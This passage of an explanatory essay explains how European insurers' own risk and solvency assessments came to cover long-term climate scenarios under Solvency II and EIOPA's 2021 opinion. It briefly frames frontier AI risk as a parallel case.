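# Climate change scenarios in insurers' own risk assessments, and what they show about assessing emerging risks such as frontier AI

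## What is an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment, and why did climate change fit it badly?

An Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) is an insurer's regular assessment of all the risks it faces and the capital it needs to withstand them. Solvency II, the European Union's rules on the capital, governance and supervision of insurers, requires one from every insurer and reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). The rules also include a separate calculation of the capital an insurer must hold. Climate change was too slow and too poorly measured for that calculation. The authorities had insurers assess it in the ORSA instead, but it reached decades beyond the few years that insurers normally consider there.

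Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar difficulty. The gravest harms that people fear from their systems have not happened, so there is no loss data for them. European insurance supervisors have for several years made firms assess climate risk, where past losses are a poor guide to future ones, and their experience is relevant to any similar rule for AI.

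### The balance sheet and the one-year test

An insurer takes premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes much later. Reduced to three lines, the balance sheet of an invented insurer might look like this:

| Item | € million |
|---|---|
| Assets (bonds, shares, property, cash) | 1,000 |
| Technical provisions | 850 |
| Own funds | 150 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), which established Solvency II, requires an insurer to value its assets at the price that informed and willing parties would agree on. Technical provisions are the amount the insurer sets aside for its obligations to policyholders, valued at what it would have to pay another insurer to take over those obligations today. That value has two parts. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of future cash flows, discounted to the present. The risk margin covers the cost of the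 capital that the other insurer would need to hold against the obligations. Own funds are the insurer's capital, roughly its assets minus its liabilities, though the legal definition also includes some subordinated debt, and commitments such as letters of credit.

A loss on either side of the balance sheet reduces own funds. If a run of storms adds €30 million to the claims the insurer must pay, technical provisions rise to €880 million and own funds fall to €120 million. If its shares and bonds lose €30 million instead, assets fall to €970 million and own funds also fall to €120 million.

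The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) sets how large that cushion must be. The European Parliament and Council defined it as the Value-at-Risk of an insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5 per cent over one year. If L is the fall in own funds over the next twelve months, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.995, so the chance of a loss greater than x is at most one in 200. If x is €100 million for the invented insurer, its €150 million of own funds cover the requirement one and a half times. People often describe this as surviving a once-in-200-years loss, which is fair as long as the calculation is understood to cover only the coming year.

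Insurers compute the SCR with a standard formula or with an internal model that their supervisor has approved. The formula has modules for underwriting risk in life, non-life and health insurance, for market risk and for the default of counterparties. Each module uses the same 99.5 per cent confidence level over one year. The formula combines the modules with correlation coefficients and adds a charge for operational risk. The legal definition limits the SCR to quantifiable risks. It covers existing business and the new business that the insurer expects to write in the following twelve months, so it excludes policies the insurer may be selling in 2040. The charge for operational risk excludes reputational risk and the risks that come from strategic decisions, through which a slow change in the world is likely to do much of its damage.

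### What the ORSA adds

The ORSA has a wider reach. Article 45 of the directive, as reproduced in *Own risk and solvency assessment* by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), requires three things of an insurer. It must assess its overall solvency needs in light of its own risk profile and business strategy, check that it continuously complies with the rules on capital and technical provisions, and judge how far its actual risks depart from the assumptions behind the SCR. To assess its solvency needs, it must identify the risks, in the short and long term, "to which it is or could be exposed". EIOPA coordinates the national supervisors, and its *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) interprets this duty as covering risks that the SCR captures only in part or not at all.

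The assessment is for the people who run the company. EIOPA named its users as the insurer's "administrative, management or supervisory body", meaning the board, and the relevant staff. The board discusses the findings and decides whether to reduce a risk now or prepare a response for later. By law the ORSA is also an integral part of the business strategy, so the board must take it into account when planning. The insurer sends the results to the national supervisor but does not publish the ORSA report. Policyholders and investors get a separate annual document, the solvency and financial condition report.

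Insurers have so far had to perform the assessment "regularly", and without delay after any significant change in their risks. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) amends Solvency II to make the assessment annual, and member states must apply the directive from 30 January 2027. Small and non-complex undertakings, which are insurers that meet the size and risk criteria for lighter rules, may do it every two years unless their supervisor wants it more often.

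Article 45 bars the use of the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement. If an insurer has an SCR of €100 million and concludes in its ORSA that it needs €130 million, its SCR remains €100 million. The supervisor can impose a capital add-on, but only under other articles with their own conditions. Because the ORSA's findings have no automatic consequences, it can accommodate rough estimates, but the board and the supervisor decide how much weight to give those findings.

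Article 45 sets no limit on how far ahead the insurer should look. National supervisors told EIOPA that insurers commonly look three to five years ahead.

### Physical risk and transition risk

Physical risk is the risk of loss from a changing climate. It can be acute, from storms, floods, fires and heatwaves, or chronic, from rising seas, higher average temperatures or scarcer water. A motor insurer pays more when hail gets worse, and a life insurer pays more when a heatwave kills elderly customers. Transition risk is the risk of loss from the move to a low-carbon economy, for instance when a carbon price lowers the value of a coal producer's shares or a new technology makes power stations that an insurer has lent against unprofitable.

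Physical risk mainly affects an insurer's claims and transition risk mainly affects its investments, but each can affect both. Sea-level rise lowers the value of coastal property that an insurer owns, and an abrupt climate policy can push carbon-intensive firms into default and so raise claims under credit insurance. In practice, insurers looked for physical risk mostly in their claims. According to EIOPA's *Opinion on Sustainability within Solvency II* (2019), a survey by the French supervisor in autumn 2018 found that 93 per cent of insurers with natural catastrophe business took physical risk into account in that business, while only 30 per cent of the 138 insurers surveyed analysed it for their assets. Many of the companies that gave evidence to EIOPA for the opinion thought that transition risk did not apply to them, or could not tell how far it did.

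In 2019 EIOPA also used a third category, liability risk, which it took from the Bank of England. This is the risk that people who suffer climate losses seek compensation from those they hold responsible. Insurers are exposed to it because they sell cover against such claims, for example to company directors. EIOPA acknowledged that liability risk was important but did not have time to analyse it. By 2021 EIOPA was following the European Commission's guidelines, which place litigation under transition risk, and it is now usual to use only two categories.

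### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely different outcomes are. The capital side of Solvency II depends on forecasts, because an insurer needs probabilities to compute a probability-weighted best estimate and a loss distribution to find the 99.5 per cent point.

In scenario analysis, the insurer supposes that a described future happens, such as one in which governments use a high carbon price to keep warming below two degrees. It then works out the effects on its investments, claims and customers, without having to state how probable that future is. EIOPA called this the "what if" nature of the exercise and accepted less precision for it than for the short-term calculations that show whether an insurer meets its SCR. The exercise tests whether the business strategy would hold up, so the insurer should include the new policies it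 would write in that future, and can use simple extrapolation for lines of business that the climate barely affects.

In a stress test the insurer or its supervisor applies a severe shock, often to today's balance sheet, and checks whether enough capital remains. Among the ORSAs that national supervisors reviewed for EIOPA was one in which four European windstorms strike in a single year and no reinsurance is left for the last of them. The insurer combined this with the default of a reinsurer and a financial crisis. (It was a reverse stress test, in which the insurer starts from failure and searches for events bad enough to cause it.)

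A stress test mostly helps judge whether an insurer has enough capital, while a long-term scenario mostly helps judge which business it should be in. The boundary between the two is blurry, however. EIOPA often groups them together as "stress tests or scenario analyses", and the United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority included an exploratory climate exercise in its 2019 insurance stress test that let firms apply events from the distant future to their current balance sheets.

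### Why climate change went to the ORSA

In August 2018 the European Commission asked EIOPA whether Solvency II properly accounted for sustainability, particularly climate change. EIOPA collected evidence from 153 individual insurers and 31 groups, consulted on a draft, and delivered its opinion on 30 September 2019. It accepted that the SCR could not fully capture the medium- and long-term effects of climate change, but advised against changing the SCR's one-year horizon. It said insurers should examine those effects through scenario analysis in their risk management and ORSA, and that national or European stress tests could help.

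The most obvious problem was the time horizon. EIOPA expected climate risks to materialise over the next 10 to 20 years, whereas the capital requirement covers only the next twelve months. The short horizon also makes sense for ordinary non-life insurance because a policy typically lasts a year, after which the insurer can raise the premium to reflect what it has paid out. By then it usually knows how much the claims will total. Twelve months after windstorm Kyrill in 2007, insurers had paid on average 93 per cent of the final claims.

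Annual repricing protects an insurer's solvency better than it protects its business. Premiums can rise until customers stop buying, and EIOPA recognised that climate change may make some risks uninsurable or unaffordable in the medium to long term. An insurer could pass the one-year test every year while losing its market. Repricing also doesn't protect the insurer's investments, some of which are long-term and hard to sell.

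The other obstacle, probably harder to remove, was the evidence needed to change capital requirements. EIOPA held that any change must rest on a "proven risk differential". It found no meaningful difference in risk between the listed shares of sustainable companies and those of other companies, and noted that a sound comparison would need data from more than one economic cycle. It wanted more detailed data before judging property and bonds. The existing capital charges for natural catastrophes were based on records of past events, but EIOPA warned that past data alone were unlikely to predict future risks well. Requiring proof from experience therefore made it hard to set capital charges for risks that lay mostly in the future.

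Lengthening the SCR's horizon would not have solved this. Finding the 99.5 per cent point of an insurer's losses over thirty years would require probabilities for government policy, technology, economic growth and the climate's response to all of them. These would then have to be applied to a portfolio that the insurer will have replaced many times by the end of the period. The industry did not object to leaving the horizon unchanged. AMICE (2019), the association of mutual and cooperative insurers, agreed that scenario analysis and stress testing were the better tools, and EIOPA's *Sustainable finance and Solvency II* (2019) reports that the authority's stakeholder group took the same view on the horizon. This agreement is weak evidence that the choice was right, since insurers have an obvious interest in preferring an analysis to a capital charge.

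EIOPA treated climate change as partly a near-term risk, because investors could suddenly revalue carbon-intensive assets and the cost of natural catastrophes was already rising. It proposed to recalibrate the capital formula's catastrophe charges every three to five years using the latest science. The European Parliament and Council have since required it to review them at least every five years, with the first review due by 29 January 2027. They also told EIOPA to report on whether assets linked to environmental harm, including fossil-fuel assets, justify capital rules of their own. The SCR can therefore reflect warming that has already changed the odds of a flood, but insurers have to assess future warming in the ORSA.

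The European Parliament and Council divided risks between the SCR and the ORSA in the same way. In recital 31, in the preamble to the 2025 directive, they reasoned that insurers can better account for some risks in the ORSA because those risks are hard to quantify or materialise over a longer period than the SCR covers. Either reason is enough, so a risk that could materialise immediately also qualifies if it is hard to quantify. The recital mentions climate change as an example ("such as climate change risks"), so the same reasoning can apply to other risks of either kind. For climate change, a new Article 45a requires long-term scenarios from insurers with material exposure, except small and non-complex ones.

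The ORSA was better suited to climate change than the SCR, but still fit it poorly. In the classification EIOPA used in 2021, short-term climate change means the next five to ten years, mid-term the next thirty and long-term the next eighty. Most insurers looked only three to five years ahead, so their assessments stopped before even the short term was over.

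## Why do firms left to themselves not assess risks decades away?

Solvency II allowed insurers to look thirty years ahead in the ORSA, but few did. For its 2021 opinion, EIOPA asked the national supervisors of all thirty countries in the European Economic Area what insurers had written about climate change in their 2019 assessments. The supervisors examined the ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three quarters of those under Solvency II. At most 13 per cent referred to climate scenarios. The true share was probably lower, because in many countries the count included insurers that discussed climate risk but analysed no scenario.

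Of the climate risk analyses that supervisors did find, 58 per cent were qualitative, 20 per cent quantitative and 22 per cent a mixture. Most covered one to five years or gave no period. Where they gave figures, these were mainly for storm and flood claims. One insurer, for example, assumed that its loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) would rise by 5 per cent a year in the lines of business that climate change affects. EIOPA found such exercises hard to distinguish from ordinary catastrophe scenarios. Few insurers started from a path for emissions or temperature, and hardly any considered the policies they would sell in future. One of the exceptions had estimated how its investments would fare between 2018 and 2033 if the world warmed by 1.5, 2 or 3 degrees.

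Insurers knew about climate change, and many listed it among their emerging risks, though in general terms. EIOPA also cited a survey by the Sustainable Insurance Forum, a network of insurance supervisors, in which 72 per cent of insurers expected climate change to affect their business. Only 15 to 20 per cent had adopted, or planned to adopt, the climate disclosures that an international task force had recommended.

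Some insurers said they went no further because climate risk was not material to them. Others cited gaps in data and knowledge, or the number of uncertain quantities they would have to estimate. Insurers also said climate change was too long-term for an assessment covering three to five years. The lack of data was a real obstacle, and EIOPA acknowledged that some supervisors had yet to start work on the subject themselves. But the insurers had chosen the three-to-five-year horizon, so it can't explain why they didn't look further.

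### The tragedy of the horizon

The best-known explanation comes from Mark Carney, who in 2015 was Governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. His speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London on 29 September that year, *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015), adapted an idea from environmental economics. In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource because most of the harm falls on others. With climate change, those others include future generations. The worst effects will arrive after the horizons of most people who could act, so the present generation "has no direct incentive to fix" the problem.

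Carney applied this argument to public authorities as well as firms. The worst effects of climate change lie beyond the business cycle and the next election. Central banks look two to three years ahead when they set interest rates, and about a decade ahead when they consider financial stability.

Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so the world can emit only a limited further amount, its carbon budget, if it is to keep warming below two degrees. Each year of delay uses up some of that budget, which makes later cuts steeper and more expensive. By the time the damage falls within a central bank's horizon, it may be too late to prevent much of it. A sudden correction would also cause losses. Carney put the carbon budget at between a fifth and a third of the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal. If governments enforced that budget and nobody found an affordable way to capture the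 carbon, investors would have to write off most of those reserves. If they all did so at once, the shock could destabilise markets.

Carney's speech made two claims. The first is that people alive now harm people who will live later, which a selfish insurer would do even with perfect foresight. The second is that firms overlook their own future losses. An assessment of a firm's own risks can directly correct only the second problem, though it might also reveal harm to others. Carney offered little evidence of how firms make decisions, so support for the second claim has to come from elsewhere.

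### Plans, discount rates and careers

The planning horizon is the easiest cause to document. EIOPA surveyed 167 insurers and three groups for *Potential undue short-term pressure from financial markets on corporates* (2019). Among the non-life companies, 53 per cent based their business strategy on a horizon of three to five years, while 54 per cent of the life companies looked further ahead. However, the longest answer on offer was "5 years or longer", so insurers with six-year and thirty-year horizons gave the same answer. EIOPA judged that the usual three to five years was too short to reflect climate risk and found no sign that insurers were consistently doing longer-term analyses.

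Discounting makes distant losses look smaller. The present value of a loss L that falls in t years is L/(1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. Suppose an insurer is certain to lose €100 million in 30 years. At a discount rate of 8 per cent the loss is worth about €10 million today, and at 2 per cent about €55 million. If the insurer could prevent the loss by spending €20 million now, the spending would be worthwhile only at discount rates below about 5.5 per cent.

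People can reasonably disagree about the right discount rate, but even at 8 per cent, a tenth of the loss remains for the board to consider. A five-year plan excludes the whole loss, whatever the rate, because the loss falls after the plan ends.

Discounting doesn't make the distant future negligible for investors either. An asset that pays €1 a year for ever, discounted at 8 per cent, gets 68 per cent of its value from payments after the fifth year. Naqvi, Burke and colleagues (2017) made a similar estimate for a typical long-term investor's portfolio in *All Swans Are Black in the Dark*. The share of value beyond year five is about 80 per cent in their text and two thirds in their chart. They also found that most share analysts and credit rating agencies forecast a company's cash flows for three to five years and extrapolated from there. Extrapolation includes risks that have already affected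 a company's results, but misses one that would first appear in year twelve. Naqvi and colleagues thought that analysts were therefore likely to misprice the energy transition and the disruption that artificial intelligence and automation could cause in services and transport.

Some analysts said they didn't look further ahead because companies published too little forward-looking data. Some argued that most companies can adapt to any long-term risk by innovating or by buying and selling businesses. But most of those interviewed agreed that a lack of demand for longer-term analysis was enough to explain the short horizon. Even equity managers who described themselves as long-term held a share for 1.7 years on average, so they had little use for a forecast twenty years ahead.

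Naqvi and colleagues worked for a think tank that wants finance to support the two-degree goal, and they studied analysts rather than insurers' risk managers. Their finding is still plausible, since most of the practitioners who commented on a draft agreed with it. Some of those who disagreed thought it was too generous to analysts, who they said often use cash-flow models only to justify a price taken from the market and from other analysts. Wharton's *Sounding the Alarm on a Looming Climate Financial Crisis* (2025) still described the effects of climate change as only starting to enter the valuation of companies and property.

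Managers' short tenures may add to the problem. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2021) argued that managers stay only briefly at institutions that may last indefinitely, so it is not rational for them to give up returns now to avoid losses after they have left. There is little evidence of this among insurers. In EIOPA's 2019 survey, companies rated pay among the least relevant influences on how long they held investments, and nearly 30 per cent gave no variable pay. However, the companies were describing their own incentives, and managers without bonuses may still favour short-term returns to win promotion.

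The same survey contains better evidence against the claim that insurers are generally short-sighted. Most of the assets EIOPA examined had more than seven years left to run, and EIOPA could not conclude that insurers focused excessively on the short term. But an insurer can hold a ten-year bond without assessing what might happen to the borrower in year nine. Insurers ranked profitability, shareholders' interests and prudential regulation as the main influences on their horizons. If regulation already has that much influence, supervisors probably have some power to lengthen those horizons.

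### The case for looking only a year ahead

Insurers may be right not to look further ahead. Warren Buffett argued this in his 2015 letter to the shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, whose largest business is insurance. A shareholder had proposed that the company report on the dangers of climate change to its insurance operation. According to Fin24's *Warren Buffett reveals winds of change in annual letter*, Buffett thought it highly likely that climate change was a major problem for the planet, but he urged the other shareholders to vote against the proposal. His reason, which Carrier Management (2016) quoted, was that insurers usually reprice their policies every year. He allowed that the worry might be justified if Berkshire sold "10- or 20-year policies at fixed prices". IR Magazine's *Yearly letter from major investor holds important lessons for IROs* quotes his conclusion that someone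 thinking only as an insurer's shareholder should leave climate change off the "list of worries".

The arithmetic supports him, within limits. If an insurer's claims were €100 million in the first year and rose by 2 per cent a year, premiums fixed at €100 million a year would bring in €1,000 million over ten years, against claims of about €1,095 million. Resetting the premium each year to match the previous year's claims would cut the shortfall to about €20 million. If the insurer could accurately forecast each coming year's claims, it would lose nothing and would not need a view of 2050. Carney accepted much of this too, telling his audience at Lloyd's that short-term policies were one reason why general insurers, which cover property and liability rather than lives, could manage physical risk in the near term.

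But some one-year policies produce claims for decades. Liability insurers learned this from asbestos, which Carney said was expected to cost them $85 billion in the United States, almost three times the loss from Superstorm Sandy. An insurer can raise next year's premium, but not the premium on policies it has already sold. Carney thought it premature to compare climate change too closely with asbestos, because lawsuits over climate damage had mostly failed by then. Similar losses from climate change are therefore possible rather than likely.

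Life insurance comes closer to Buffett's exception, since many life insurers make promises that last for decades. Heatwave deaths would increase their life insurance claims but reduce their pension payments. Their larger exposure is probably in the investments that back those promises. Carney put British insurers' assets at almost £2 trillion, held to match liabilities that often span decades. Repricing policies doesn't protect these investments, and an insurer selling a coal company's bonds after other investors have lost faith in them will get a poor price.

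Repricing can even harm an insurer's investments. When underwriters sensibly withdraw flood cover from an area, property there loses value, including any the insurer owns. Yet in the ORSAs that supervisors reviewed for EIOPA, only a few insurers had examined how physical risk would affect their investments.

Annual repricing also depends on customers being able to afford the new price. After two hurricanes hit the United States in 1992, several insurers left the market and premiums rose by up to 40 per cent in parts of Florida. Carney said that storms in a few places in the Caribbean left householders unable to buy private cover. Mortgage lending dried up, house prices collapsed and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods. Britain set up Flood Re, a publicly backed scheme, to keep flood insurance affordable for half a million homes. An insurer that withdraws in time can keep its capital, leaving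 householders and the state to bear the loss.

The loss to the insurer is future business. Insurance covered only 35 per cent of losses from extreme weather across Europe when EIOPA wrote its 2021 opinion, and higher premiums could reduce that share. Reinsurance may also become too expensive for smaller insurers in some markets. The move to a low-carbon economy can also take away customers. For example, a marine insurer earns less if ships carry less oil and gas.

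How much this matters depends on the insurer. Berkshire can move its capital from Florida property to another business, so Buffett's advice may have been sound for his own shareholders. A small mutual that insures homes along one stretch of coast has far fewer choices, and might need most of the intervening decades to merge with another insurer, find new lines of business or persuade the local authorities to build sea defences.

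## What did EIOPA ask for in 2021?

In an opinion published on 19 April 2021, EIOPA told national supervisors what to expect from insurers on climate change. Each insurer should find out whether climate change was a material risk to its business. If it was, the insurer should normally analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one with less than two degrees of warming and one with more. EIOPA presented these expectations as an application of existing law.

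### An opinion addressed to supervisors

EU law gives EIOPA the task of bringing national supervisors' practices closer together, and it can do this by issuing opinions to them. These opinions don't bind insurers. They affect an insurer only when its national supervisor acts on them, for example by questioning an ORSA report that leaves out climate change.

EIOPA's choice of verbs shows how strong it thought the legal basis was for each request. Supervisors should "require" insurers to include climate risk in their governance, risk management and ORSA, since Solvency II already covered every risk an insurer is or could be exposed to. They should "expect" insurers to analyse long-term scenarios, and "encourage" larger insurers to publish climate information.

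EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on draft Opinion* (2020) set out the duties insurers already had. An insurer's risk management had to cover risks that the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) leaves out. Its assessment of solvency needs had to be forward-looking and allow for changes in its strategy and in the economy. Under EIOPA's guidelines, insurers were to address all material risks, quantifiable or not, take a medium- or long-term perspective "as appropriate", and use a wide range of stress tests or scenarios "where appropriate".

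Under those qualifications, an insurer could list climate change among its emerging risks, keep to its three-year plan and say that it had judged a longer view inappropriate. Its supervisor had no agreed standard for challenging that judgement, and the supervisors of thirty countries might each have set a different one. This probably helps explain why so few 2019 ORSAs contained climate scenarios even though the law already covered the risk.

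EIOPA gave supervisors something to check by naming climate change. An insurer that found no material climate risk now had to explain how it reached that conclusion, so its supervisor could query a report that didn't mention climate change. An insurer that did find a material risk had to run a minimum number of scenarios and report a list of items. The general duty remained as vague as before for every other slow or poorly measured risk.

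Naming one risk can also distract insurers from others. AMICE, the mutual insurers' association, replied to the draft in *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion on the use of climate change risk* (2021). It warned that a fixed requirement could produce "tunnel vision", with insurers missing other important developments. A small insurer's risk team has limited time, so working on the climate of 2050 may leave less time for cyber attacks.

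Insurers had good reason to take the opinion seriously despite its legal form. EIOPA said that after two years it would start monitoring how supervisors applied it. In *EIOPA opinion*, a briefing note for the consultancy Milliman, Clarke and Lehane (2021) therefore thought insurers would probably come under pressure in 2021 and 2022. The European Commission had also already drafted an amendment that would add sustainability risks to the detailed Solvency II rules on risk management and the ORSA.

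### From the materiality assessment to the report

An insurer begins by identifying its material climate risks. Under Solvency II, a risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of the people who use the ORSA, mainly the board. EIOPA wanted insurers to combine qualitative and quantitative analysis for this step. For the qualitative analysis, it provided two tables, one for non-life insurance and one for life and health, that link each source of climate risk to the risk categories insurers already use. The non-life table includes, for example, unexpectedly high claims on cover for new green technologies because insurers lacked data and priced the cover too low. The life and health table includes infectious diseases that spread to new regions as the world warms.

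For the quantitative part, an insurer could look at the carbon footprint of its investments and the location of the property it insures. Even at this stage it has to look ahead, because rising seas may expose sites that are safe from floods today. EIOPA also told supervisors that insurers should not be too quick to dismiss physical risk just because reinsurance currently covers it. Some insurers had made that argument in their 2019 ORSAs.

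The insurer then analyses the material risks over both short and long periods. The short-term analysis covers transition risk as well as storms and floods, since a government can introduce a carbon tax at any time. The long-term analysis is meant to inform the insurer's strategy, and this is where the two scenarios come in:

- In one, global warming stays below 2°C and preferably does not exceed 1.5°C, in line with the EU's commitments.
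- In the other, it exceeds 2°C.

EIOPA took this pair from the Commission's guidelines on climate reporting by large companies. An insurer can treat one scenario as the reference and measure the other against it. The cooler scenario could still be the more harmful one for an insurer. EIOPA noted that keeping warming below two degrees would require larger yearly cuts in emissions than the world had managed in any year of the past century, even during the deepest recessions. An insurer with large investments in oil and gas might therefore lose more in the cooler scenario, while one that mostly insures houses on flood plains might lose more in the hotter one.

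Temperature alone is a poor guide to how disruptive the transition would be. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, published scenarios in 2020 that insurers could use instead of writing their own. These include an orderly and a disorderly transition that both keep warming below two degrees. An insurer that chose only the orderly one would meet the temperature condition while avoiding most of the shock to its investments. EIOPA partly addressed this by asking each insurer to cover a sufficiently wide range of physical and transition risks within its two scenarios. It also accepted other combinations of temperatures where an insurer thought them more suitable.

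EIOPA was less definite about the time horizon. It said a horizon of decades "may be appropriate" and gave periods of 5 to 10, 30 and 80 years only as examples. An insurer whose scenarios ended in 2050 could therefore meet the expectation.

Finally, the insurer presents the analysis in its ORSA report. The report should cover:

- all material exposures to climate risk and how the insurer assessed materiality, with reasons if it found no material risk
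- the methods and main assumptions, including those behind the long-term scenarios
- the results, in figures and in words, and the conclusions the insurer drew from them.

EIOPA also expected an insurer's confidential ORSA report to be consistent with what the insurer published about climate risk under EU reporting rules. Supervisors can compare the two, which makes it harder for an insurer to give them a different account of its exposure than it gives investors.

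### Lower standards for longer horizons

EIOPA told supervisors to expect less precision from long-term scenarios than from the short-term part of the ORSA, where errors can hide a breach of the SCR. A board deciding whether to keep insuring coastal homes needs to know whether claims might rise by a tenth or triple, but gains little from an estimate to the nearest million euros.

Insurers could also go more than a year without updating the long-term analysis, provided they could show that they had taken on no new material exposures. EIOPA reasoned that scenarios covering a wide range of risks over several decades are less sensitive to short-term developments. Insurers could also update only part of the analysis, for instance when better data became available for one kind of flood.

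Insurers with no experience of climate scenarios could begin with a largely qualitative analysis. Such an insurer might describe how a high carbon price would affect the companies whose bonds it holds, and which customers it might lose, without projecting its balance sheet.

These concessions answered most of the reasons insurers had given for doing so little in 2019. An insurer can't easily plead a lack of data if its supervisor will accept a reasoned description. But low standards can become permanent. EIOPA wanted supervisors to look for "a systematic improvement" in the scope and sophistication of the quantitative work, at a pace that suited the size, nature and complexity of each insurer's climate exposures. It set no deadline for moving from written descriptions to quantitative analysis, so whether the analysis improved would depend largely on how persistent each national supervisor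 was.

### What insurers objected to

EIOPA published the draft on 5 October 2020 and took comments until 5 January 2021. It asked twelve questions, including whether insurers should assess long-term climate risk at all and whether the draft left them enough freedom to make their own assessment.

Few objected to the general aim. Insurance Europe, the federation of Europe's national insurance associations, agreed in *Insurers warn EIOPA against prescriptiveness in ORSA climate risk requirements* that forward-looking management of climate risk was important. But it wanted each insurer to decide whether to carry out forward-looking analyses, and wanted scenarios only from insurers that faced material climate risks. It argued that this freedom would let insurers take account of their own risks and of regional differences.

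AMICE went further and called any quantitative outlook beyond ten years "pure speculation", because unpredictable developments would overshadow the effects of climate change. It also thought long-term scenarios largely unnecessary, because climate change is gradual and insurers can adjust their premiums, reinsurance and investments as they go. Their claims models also pick up new trends from recent experience, it argued. AMICE pointed out that private insurers had adapted to new technology, wars and the collapse of communism.

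It allowed one exception to this argument, a "global cascade of tipping points", but that exception is a large one. A model updated with recent claims works well if the next few years resemble the last few, and an insurer can't know from those claims whether an abrupt change is coming. Scenarios are most useful when gradual adjustment would fail.

AMICE's point about speculation is stronger, but it is mainly an argument against precise figures. AMICE agreed that long-term climate risks were relevant to the ORSA and said that insurers could assess long-term scenarios only qualitatively. EIOPA eventually allowed beginners to do something similar.

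AMICE also pointed to an exploratory exercise run by the French supervisor, which used climate scenarios covering several decades. AMICE said the many simplifications had left insurers with no useful results, and it feared that such exercises would give boards a false sense of control. This is only the view of an association whose members bear the cost, but the danger is plausible, since a board may trust a figure for 2050 more than the assumptions behind it justify.

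AMICE also worried that climate scenarios in the ORSA might "lead to higher capital requirements". A bad scenario result could not raise the SCR by itself, but a supervisor who reads about a serious weakness in an ORSA may look more closely at the insurer and consider a capital add-on.

AMICE also complained that the draft asked too much of small insurers and ignored proportionality, the principle that duties should match an insurer's size and risks. This was slightly unfair, because the draft did mention a proportionate approach, though only in general terms.

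### What changed in the final text

EIOPA kept the two temperature ranges, the long horizon and the duty to explain a finding of no material risk. Most of its changes made the work lighter:

| Subject | Draft, October 2020 | Final opinion, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Insurers can use simpler methods for long-term scenarios | Supervisors should also expect less precise projections |
| Frequency | No provision | Supervisors should expect less frequent analysis, and insurers can skip annual updates if they justify it |
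| Time horizon | Decades "may be appropriate" | The same, with example periods of 5–10, 30 and 80 years |
| Insurers without material climate risk | They explain their conclusion | They explain their conclusion and need not run the two scenarios |
| Proportionality | A general reference | The pace and detail of quantitative work should match the insurer's climate exposures |
| Insurers without experience | They build up capacity, drawing on the industry's expertise in catastrophe modelling | They can start with a largely qualitative analysis |

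Some of these changes were smaller than they look. The draft already applied the two scenarios only to material risks, so the exemption for insurers without such risks mostly stated what the draft had implied. The draft also accepted simpler methods, although it mentioned them in a paragraph about the difficulties of long-term projections. In the final opinion, EIOPA gave precision and frequency their own heading and said that supervisors should apply the lower standard. The permission to skip annual updates was new, and probably saved insurers more work than any other change.

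The changes match many of the industry's complaints, so the consultation probably influenced them, though EIOPA may have had other reasons. EIOPA moved away from what the industry wanted on the time horizon. AMICE had asked for scenarios of no more than five to ten years, and EIOPA's examples now labelled that period "short-term".

EIOPA also left insurers more freedom than it had once planned. In 2019 it wanted to develop a consistent set of quantitative parameters for climate scenarios, which insurers could adopt where appropriate. Its stakeholder group, the IRSG, advised it that year to set out general principles instead, because a meaningful standard set might be hard to find. The 2021 opinion fixed the temperature ranges and left carbon prices, growth rates and flood losses to the insurer. EIOPA still said it wanted "a degree of standardisation" in the long run.

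That prospect continued to worry the industry. In 2022, EIOPA followed the opinion with 140 pages of practical guidance. According to riskcompliance.biz, it meant the guidance to lower costs, particularly for small and mid-sized insurers. Insurance Europe's *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA's climate change ORSA guidance* (2022) warned that even optional guidance could become a "de facto standard", because supervisors might ask insurers to justify any departure from it.

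The argument about time horizons also continued. According to EIOPA's *Feedback Statement* on the guidance, some respondents said that such long scenarios would be of little use for management decisions because insurers' action plans are short-term. In its reply to a 2024 consultation paper, the German insurers' association (GDV) still argued that EIOPA should not require a horizon of more than 15 years. It called the make-up of an insurer's assets and non-life obligations in 2050 "purely speculative".

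### Costs and benefits without figures

In a cost-benefit analysis attached to the opinion, EIOPA wrote that risk managers would need more staff time and insurers would have to pay for outside help, including to develop complex models. Central functions such as risk management are a greater burden for small companies, though the analysis may also be simpler for a small insurer that operates in one or two local markets. EIOPA expected the gradual start to limit the initial expense.

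EIOPA thought the main benefits would be that policyholders were better protected and that insurers' businesses were still viable decades later. Insurers that planned ahead could also find new products to sell and help keep cover affordable. EIOPA also expected insurers that took account of climate risk to reduce activities that harm the climate, although it had designed the exercise to examine risks to insurers.

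EIOPA gave no figures for these costs and benefits. In the draft it was "convinced" that the benefits outweighed the costs, but in the final version it was "confident" that they would "most likely" do so, and it acknowledged that it had not directly estimated the cost of developing the tools. AMICE claimed that costs exceeded benefits when scenarios went beyond an insurer's planning horizon or were out of proportion to its risks, but it gave no figures either.

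One of EIOPA's arguments about cost was weak. EIOPA said the opinion only confirmed and clarified existing law, which suggests that insurers should already have been bearing much of the expense, but also that they should already have been getting the benefits. Most insurers had not been doing the work, so the opinion was likely to bring both new costs and new benefits, and nobody had measured either.

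## What does the amended Solvency II Directive require?

Directive (EU) 2025/2 turns most of what EIOPA asked for in 2021 into law. The rules on climate scenarios are in the new Article 45a, which member states must apply from 30 January 2027. Other amendments require insurers to consider pandemics in the ORSA, set targets for their sustainability risks and publish part of what they find.

### Article 45a

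The first paragraph requires every insurer, whatever its size, to assess whether it has any material exposure to climate risk and to demonstrate the materiality of that exposure in its ORSA. The wording is slightly odd, because an insurer with no material exposure has no materiality to demonstrate. The European Parliament and Council probably meant that an insurer must support its answer either way, since they wrote in recital 31 that all insurers should make the assessment.

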